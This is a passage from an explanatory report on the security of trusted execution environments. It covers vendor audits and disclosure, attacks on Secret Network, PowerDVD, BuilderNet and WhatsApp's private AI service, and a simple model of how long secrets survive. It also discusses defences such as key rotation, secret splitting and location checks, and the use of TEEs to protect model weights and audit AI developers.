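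Google and AMD published a joint review of AMD's security processor in 2022. Google's first review of TDX followed in April 2023 and found ten security problems. Microsoft later reviewed TDX with Intel.

Google's engineers and Intel spent five months in 2025 on the latest audit, which uncovered the migration flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*. They found five vulnerabilities and another 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements. The migration flaw let a host take over a confidential virtual machine completely, and the other four vulnerabilities could leak the TDX module's own confidential memory. Intel had patched all five by the time the report came out in February 2026, but left some of the smaller problems for later releases.

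The audit also suggests how publishing code can help outsiders find flaws. Swidowski and colleagues had Google's Gemini model check the module for code that could leak secrets when the processor runs instructions before it knows they are needed. Gemini went through 97 functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports. Nearly half were duplicates, and many others were false alarms. After three days of sorting, people had identified 16 genuine patterns. Intel had already fixed nine, two were harmless on existing hardware, and five were new. Intel issued three CVEs for the new patterns, so AI apparently helped to find three of the audit's five vulnerabilities. Because the code is public, independent researchers or attackers could run a similar search.

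An audit done with the vendor's help is not fully independent. Google depends on Intel for the chips it rents out, and Intel set the publication date. Even so, Google published 84 pages of detail about flaws in a product that it sells, and criticised Intel for writing the module in C, a language that makes memory errors easy. The main limit was access. The reviewers could not see the code of MCHECK at all, and they left out side channels and an unfinished program that supervises migrations.

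### What outsiders cannot check

On this evidence, Intel and AMD are fairly open about the existence of flaws that outsiders report. They publish the flaws, credit the finders and usually have repairs ready before publication. They are less open about how serious the flaws are, and AMD in particular says too little for customers to judge. Both take longer to disclose flaws than is usual for ordinary software, though some of the delay protects customers.

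This verdict covers only what is publicly known. Outsiders cannot tell how many flaws a vendor has fixed without disclosing them, or check that a closed component such as MCHECK received the repair the vendor describes.

It is also hard to establish when a vendor first knew about a flaw. Daniel Moghimi reported Downfall, which leaked data from the registers of Intel processors and also affected SGX enclaves, in August 2022. Intel kept it under embargo until August 2023, when it published the flaw and released new microcode. That November, a group of customers sued Intel, claiming that two outside reports had warned it about this kind of flaw in 2018 and that it had kept selling vulnerable chips for years. If they are right, the delay was about five years. Their complaint is only one side's account, but Intel's advisory doesn't settle the question because it gives the date of the repair and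 not of the first warning.

Whether anyone has used these flaws is also uncertain. Google found no evidence of attacks on its customers through four of the five TDX vulnerabilities, and it had never enabled the feature that the fifth required. But Google could check only its own servers. An operator that used such a flaw against its customers would hold the logs and have a strong reason to report finding nothing.

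## What should a system that relies on enclaves assume about them?

An operator that used a flaw against the clinic would have a strong reason to hide it, so the clinic can't wait for proof of an attack to act. It has to assume that someone will break the TEE while the clinic still depends on it, and limit in advance how much a break can expose. In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues attacked two commercial systems that had each done only part of this. Secret Network, a blockchain, accepted only machines that Intel rated as trusted, but had no practical way to replace the secret they held. PowerDVD, a film-playing program, used a copy-protection scheme that allows for revoking leaked keys, but accepted machines with known flaws.

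### Secret Network's single seed

A blockchain is a database that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain together. Most blockchains let anyone read every transaction. Secret Network is a blockchain that has processed private transactions inside SGX enclaves since September 2020. Its currency was worth about $150 million in total by October 2022. Every node held the same 256-bit number, called the consensus seed, from which the network derived the keys to all messages and account balances. The seed had not changed since the network began.

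An operator needed about $35,100 of the currency to propose new blocks of transactions, but only a passing attestation and a fee that Genkin and Garman put at under a dollar to receive the seed. The network chose this lower requirement so that services such as transaction browsers could query the encrypted data. Some server chips share the flawed design that ÆPIC Leak exploits, and the network was also accepting non-server machines by mistake. Its users had believed that the attack did not affect them, because the documentation restricted nodes to server hardware and the original attack had used other chips.

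With the seed, van Schaik and colleagues could read every private transaction on the network, past and future. They tested this only on their own transactions and on an image they had stored privately for the purpose. They could not have stolen money, because the nodes agree on transactions without relying on enclaves.

The researchers told the network's developers on 3 October 2022, and Secret Network says all active nodes had upgraded by 2 November. The developers first blocked new nodes and then admitted only processor types without the ÆPIC flaw. This kept out new attackers, but nobody could rule out that an earlier attacker had copied the seed.

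A later upgrade introduced a new seed. According to Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*, the upgrade did not re-encrypt existing data, so anyone with the old seed can still read it. New nodes received both seeds because they needed the old one to read the older data, so one compromised new node could still expose both old and new data. The developers were working on a way to re-encrypt the old data, but that would not protect copies an attacker had already made.

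Secret Network also stopped waiting for Intel to act. Its *Proposals of #264* (2023) dealt with another flaw, for which Intel planned to start refusing unpatched machines on 19 September. The developers proposed that the network immediately admit only patched machines, and gave existing nodes until 21 August to patch, 29 days before Intel's date.

Secret Network's shared secret remained a weakness. In 2025 the WireTap researchers joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the seed. Chuang and colleagues then obtained the master key another way, by taking a private key directly from a node's enclave. Before WireTap became public, Secret Network had suspended new nodes, drawn up a list of trusted ones and changed the seed again. It says the researchers took nothing from the main network and that it has no evidence that anyone else did.

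In 2022 a competitor, Phala, argued that the network's secrecy depended on its least secure node. For example, if each of 80 nodes independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that none of them leaks the seed is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%.

### PowerDVD's unpatched customers

PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on personal computers. It kept the discs' decryption keys in an SGX enclave to protect them from the computer's owner. PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, accepted outdated machines to keep its less technical customers.

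Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, an attack that had been public for four years, to take an attestation key from an unpatched computer. They ran PowerDVD's key-downloading enclave as an ordinary program and used the attestation key to sign a false report that it was running inside SGX. CyberLink's server accepted the report and sent real decryption keys. The researchers used them to play a disc in a different program, on a Linux computer without SGX.

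Intel had already dropped SGX from its newer processors for personal computers, so many of PowerDVD's customers had old machines that could never become fully trusted. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting them. They recommended giving different keys to small groups of customers. If a copied film appeared, CyberLink could then trace the leak to a group and revoke its keys, though this would protect only later discs.

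CyberLink's choice is easier to defend than it looks, because a leaked film key costs a studio some sales and the next disc can use new keys. Secret Network had much more reason to be strict, since a leaked consensus seed permanently exposes people's financial histories.

### The services affected in 2025

WireTap demonstrated its attack on four blockchain networks (Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE). On the day the attack became public, Phala (2025) announced that it would abandon SGX for the newer TDX, which it called "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, Chuang and colleagues forged TDX attestations and broke the protection of applications built with Phala's toolkit, dstack. TDX has the same weakness as SGX, deterministic memory encryption.

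BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. An operator who can see customers' pending trades can profit by trading ahead of them, so BuilderNet uses TDX to hide the trades from operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator with an interposer could still trade ahead of customers undetected. BuilderNet's developer, Flashbots, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy. On the real network, operators must use approved cloud companies, and BuilderNet checks their network addresses as well as their attestations. Flashbots therefore saw no need for changes.

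An engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, reviewed these responses in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Every network that replied publicly either already restricted who could run a machine or started to, rather than rely on a valid attestation alone.

### What a patch can recover

Suppose that an attacker breaks the TEE on the clinic's server, and that the vendor repairs the flaw three months later.

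| What the attacker has | Does a patch help? | What the clinic still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A way into future sessions | Yes, if the clinic refuses unpatched machines | Replace every key the old server held |
| Records the attacker has already decrypted | No | Tell the patients |
| Recorded traffic or stored files encrypted with a leaked key | No | Treat them as public, even if the clinic re-encrypts its own copies |
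| Influence over results the clinic accepted from a forged TEE | No | Find those results and compute them again |

The third row is easy to overlook. An attacker can copy encrypted files for years without being able to read them, then decrypt them all with one stolen key. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' summary of their work on Secret Network, includes a demonstration of this that let visitors read any past transaction on the test network.

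The last row concerns integrity. If the clinic accepted a diagnosis from a program running outside a TEE, the operator could have changed it. The clinic could not tell from a later patch to the server whether the old diagnosis was right.

### How long can a secret last?

A simple model gives a sense of the risk to long-lived secrets. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that attacks which extract attestation keys become public at random, at an average rate of r a year. The probability that a secret held for T years escapes all of them is:

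P = exp(−rT)

Intel's record suggests a value for r. Defuse.ca lists three attacks that yielded the keys needed to forge attestations: Foreshadow in 2018, SGAxe in 2020 and ÆPIC Leak in 2022. WireTap and TEE.fail followed in 2025, making five in almost nine years, or 0.56 a year. Those two use the same technique on different memory, and counting them as one gives 0.45 a year. Both also need physical access, and leaving them out gives about one attack every three years. A round value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for anyone concerned about physical attacks, though a little high for others.

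| Rate | Held for 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One break every three years (r = 0.33) | 72% | 37% | 3.6% |
| One break every two years (r = 0.5) | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |

In 2023 defuse.ca advised against placing much trust in a TEE for moderately sensitive work until the rate fell to about one such break every three years. Software attacks on Intel have been about that rare since 2018. But as the first row shows, that rate is low enough only for secrets that expire quickly. A secret would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years only if breaks came about once every 95 years. At r = 0.5, or one break every two years, a secret has a 90% chance of staying safe only if it needs to last no more than about 77 days.

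The model is crude, and its errors run in both directions. It exaggerates the danger to a careful customer in several ways:

- Each attack affects only some processors. No generation in van Schaik and colleagues' survey was open to both Foreshadow and ÆPIC Leak. A clinic that uses a single generation will escape some breaks.
- An attacker also has to reach a machine that holds the secret, or be able to trick the clinic into sending it elsewhere.
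- A repair may arrive before the flaw becomes public, and the clinic's operator may install it in time.

Other errors make the model too optimistic. It counts only published attacks, and defuse.ca suggests assuming that governments know of others. It also treats each break as a chance event that a secret may survive, although no patch can stop the memory-bus attacks on existing servers. The 61% chance of a secret lasting the year doesn't apply to a machine in a hostile owner's hands, because the owner can buy the equipment for those attacks now.

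The assumption that breaks are random and independent is also doubtful. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all appeared within about a month because several teams were working on cheap interposers at the same time. The rate may also change as AI makes it easier to search for flaws. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but if the rate stays close to the historical one, a system that needs one secret to stay safe for ten years is likely to fail.

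### Demanding patches and changing keys

The clinic's first defence is to require the newest patch level and ask for Intel's "early" reference data. This closes published flaws soonest, but the clinic may have to stop work if its provider is late to patch. Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to go further and refuse affected machines as soon as a flaw is public, without waiting for the vendor's recovery. In 2023, Secret Network acted several weeks before Intel did. However, a strict rule would not have stopped the SGAxe or TEE.fail attacks, since both worked on fully patched machines.

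Frequent key changes limit how much a single break exposes. Suppose the clinic keeps records for ten years and, at r = 0.5, expects five breaks in that time. With one permanent key, the first break would expose everything. If the clinic instead used a new key each month and kept the old ones off the rented server, each break would expose one month of records, and five breaks would expose five months out of 120, or about 4%.

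This assumes that each break ends within the month. An attacker who can exploit an undisclosed flaw for a year can take each new key as it arrives and read twelve months of the clinic's records. Frequent key changes also mean that the clinic has to keep track of many keys, and it can't search old records on the server without sending the old keys back. Secret Network had the same problem when it gave new nodes both seeds.

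### Splitting a secret between vendors

The clinic could also split a key so that neither piece alone reveals anything about it, then keep one piece in an Intel TEE and the other in an AMD TEE. An attacker would then have to break both TEEs to recover the key.

Splitting a key between two vendors offers limited protection by itself. If each vendor suffers breaks independently at r = 0.5, the chance that at least one piece survives three years is 40%, compared with 22% for an undivided key. Over ten years, the chance for the split key falls to 1.3%.

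Splitting works much better if the clinic replaces the pieces regularly, so that an old Intel piece is useless with a new AMD one. With monthly replacement, the attacker has to break both vendors' enclaves in the same month. The chance is about 0.17% a month, so the key has an 82% chance of lasting ten years. This again assumes that each break lasts no more than a month and that the vendors' flaws are unrelated. Memory-bus attacks violate both assumptions, since TEE.fail and DDRop work on both Intel and AMD servers, and nobody can repair the flaws they exploit on those servers. Against those attacks, different operators need to hold the pieces in different buildings.

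The clinic also needs a way to use the key. If one server puts the pieces together to decrypt a record, an attacker who breaks into that server gets the whole key. Multi-party computation avoids this by letting several machines calculate with their pieces without combining them, but it is slower and creates a lot of network traffic.

Relying on several vendors also makes attestation more complicated. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that each type of TEE needs its own verification code, and that cloud companies add their own variations. One widely used verifier treats Intel and AMD machines on Azure as two separate platforms, distinct from the same hardware elsewhere. Much of this code reads data that an attacker could have written, and in existing verifiers a bug in the code for one platform can compromise the checks for all of them. *TrustMee* proposes running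 each platform's code in a sandbox, which would keep such a bug from affecting the other platforms' checks but would not make the TEE itself any safer.

### Checking where a machine is

After TEE.fail, many projects began to check a machine's location as well as its attestation. The strictest version of this check uses a list of individual processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure building.

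Cloud companies differ in how well they help users verify that a machine is running in their cloud. According to the Ritual engineer, Microsoft Azure signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in its cloud. Secret Network now uses this statement to admit Azure nodes automatically, while other nodes need approval. Google did not sign such a statement for TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines, so someone could run Google's published start-up firmware on a TDX machine at home and produce an attestation that looked like one from Google's cloud. Google was reportedly working on a fix in 2026.

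Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the engineer wrote, Intel had not released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Secret Network's *Secret Labs response to tee.fail DDR5 vulnerability* describes another approach, Proof of Cloud, in which a group of TEE operators verify the location of each other's servers. So far, someone has to check each processor in person, which is too slow for a large network.

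A location check still requires the clinic to trust the company that owns the building, which usually also vouches for the location. The check helps against everyone else, and that may be enough for most clinics. It does little against a government that can order the company to cooperate secretly. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that having nodes in several countries doesn't solve this if every node holds the same secret, since an order in one country is enough to expose it.

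### Protecting results without trusting the chip

A system can protect the correctness of its results more easily than the secrecy of its data. If the clinic runs the same calculation with three operators and one result differs, it knows that something is wrong. One honest operator is enough to reveal a false result, so each extra operator makes the check stronger. But each extra operator also receives the patient records and could leak them.

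Repeating every calculation with three operators triples the cost. The clinic could instead repeat a random sample on its own computers. If an operator had falsified 5% of the results, rechecking 60 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false result. Sampling works only if the calculation gives the same answer each time, and it would probably miss an operator that changed a single important diagnosis.

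A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic alternative that doesn't depend on any chip. It lets the clinic verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the data behind it. But Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that these proofs require more computation as the calculation grows more complex, which makes them impractical for heavy work such as building a large program or running an AI model on graphics processors. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them, is the corresponding technique for secrecy. In 2023, Defuse.ca considered it impractical for most uses.

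Secret Network used enclaves for privacy but sensibly did not rely on them to decide who owned which coins, so the 2022 attack could not affect anyone's money.

### A plan for the day of the break

Genkin and Garman tell developers to assume that SGX will break and to prepare for the next recovery in advance. For the clinic, a plan would need at least these steps:

1. Stop sending data to affected processors, even if the vendor's reference data still list them as up to date.
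2. Replace every key that an affected machine held, including keys to other systems.
3. Work out which records those machines processed while they were vulnerable, and which results the clinic relied on.
4. Decide in advance who has to be told, and who can order the service to shut down.

Secret Network got stuck at the second step in 2022. It could keep new machines out within weeks, but its protocol made the seed very hard to change. A developer can avoid this by replacing all the keys on a schedule, as a rehearsal for an emergency.

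Revoking individual chips is less reliable. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod points out that someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installs it. The clinic would then revoke the key only after someone had misused it, if it found out at all. Attackers could also target revocation. Under Intel's older attestation system, each check took longer as the list of revoked machines grew. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that an attacker with $36 million could extract and publish about 720,000 keys, after which an attestation by any machine in the same group would take about an hour.

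### Private AI services

Companies now use TEEs to run AI models on private data. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but a phone may be too weak to run a large model that summarises them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that instead sends the messages to a TEE that uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

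The security firm Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks of work on an audit before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several concerned the way WhatsApp checked the TEE, not the TEE itself:

- WhatsApp did not compare the patch level in AMD's report with the one in the certificate for the signing key. An attacker with a key from an old, broken version could therefore have written a newer version number into the report.
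- The attestation gave no guarantee of freshness, so an attacker might have reused an old report. Trail of Bits rated this as high severity.
- WhatsApp did not check that the processor belonged to Meta. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, a key from any compromised SEV-SNP processor would have been enough to impersonate the service.

With the first flaw, AMD's versioned keys would not have protected anyone, because WhatsApp ignored the link between key and patch level. The auditors also found that WhatsApp initially did not check the security of the Nvidia processors at all. Heise online reports that Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch.

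Trail of Bits also noted that outsiders could not rebuild the software image to check its contents, a common failing according to Wilde and colleagues. It found that an attacker could record the encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if a powerful enough quantum computer becomes available. No repair to the processor would help with that, because the attacker would already have the recordings.

Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a series of reviews that Google commissioned, first of the architecture and then of selected components. NCC Group considered its coverage reasonable but noted gaps, including in its review of attestation between the public-facing servers and those that run the model. Both companies chose and paid their auditors, but they published reports with unflattering findings.

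Such services have one advantage over Secret Network, because a server that answers a request and keeps nothing has to protect each message for only a few seconds. A break next year cannot expose today's summary if the server deletes the message and uses new encryption keys for each session. An attacker who impersonates the service with a forged attestation can still collect messages until someone notices.

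### Protecting model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company that wants to run its model on other people's servers could keep the weights in a TEE. The weights would be more like Secret Network's seed than WhatsApp's messages, because every server would hold the same valuable secret. If the weights leaked, the company couldn't replace them as it would a key. It could only train a new model, which is expensive, and the thief would still have the old one.

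Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. But weights lose value as better models appear. At r = 0.5, if a model is worth stealing for only one year, there is a 61% chance that no break exposes its weights in that time, compared with 22% if it is worth stealing for three years.

A careful company would run its weights only on a listed set of processors in guarded buildings, as it probably would even without a TEE. The TEE adds protection against software attacks by the host. It can't safely replace the guards, so a company that ships its weights to a customer's data centre should assume that a determined customer can read them.

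### Checking what AI developers do

TEEs could also help outsiders verify an AI developer's claims without seeing its code or weights. Imamura, who works at the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes running an audit inside a TEE. The TEE runs a publicly known test on a private file and signs a certificate that contains the file's hash and the result. A customer can later check that a server is using a file with the same hash. In one of his examples, the file contains a language model's weights, and the certificate gives the model's score for resisting malicious instructions.

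The proposal assumes that the developer may be dishonest and allows for new flaws in the enclave. If a flaw leads to a TCB recovery, certificates from the old patch level stop being valid, and the developer must rerun the audit on a repaired machine. This is a good design for a test that is easy to repeat, but a customer who used Intel's default reference data could keep accepting an old certificate for up to a year after the flaw became public.

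Imamura's working prototype is much smaller than the proposal. It scans a Python script inside SGX, on an Azure server with a third-generation Xeon, and produces a certificate. He acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and show only the flattering ones, so customers should specify the tests they want. Because TEE.fail could let a developer that owned the machine extract its attestation key and sign any result, he recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the machines.

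Some proposals for governing AI would go further and use attested chips to check what developers do with them, such as how much computing power they use to train a model. Reissuing certificates would be much harder here. A developer can retest a finished model in hours or days, but can't cheaply repeat a training run that took months. If researchers found a flaw that had already existed during the run, an inspector would have a validly signed report that could be false, and repairing the chip wouldn't show what had happened. The inspector would need other evidence, such as electricity records or saved copies of the model that it could use to recompute a random sample of the training steps.

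The developer in such a scheme would also own the chips, or at least control the building they are in. It would have skilled engineers, years to study the chips and possibly billions of dollars at stake. The survival model does not apply here, because the developer could use an existing attack on current servers. A location check would not help either, since the chips would be where the developer said they were.

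Such schemes would therefore need hardware that resists tampering by its owner, or inspectors who can examine the hardware in person. Flashbots points to several research projects on tamper-resistant hardware, including FlexHEG, which is aimed at AI chips in data centres. The Ritual engineer describes another, the Trustless TEE Initiative. Under its plan, a tamper-resistant signing chip alone will take four years. An update cannot add tamper resistance to the chips that AI developers have already installed, which may stay in use for years.
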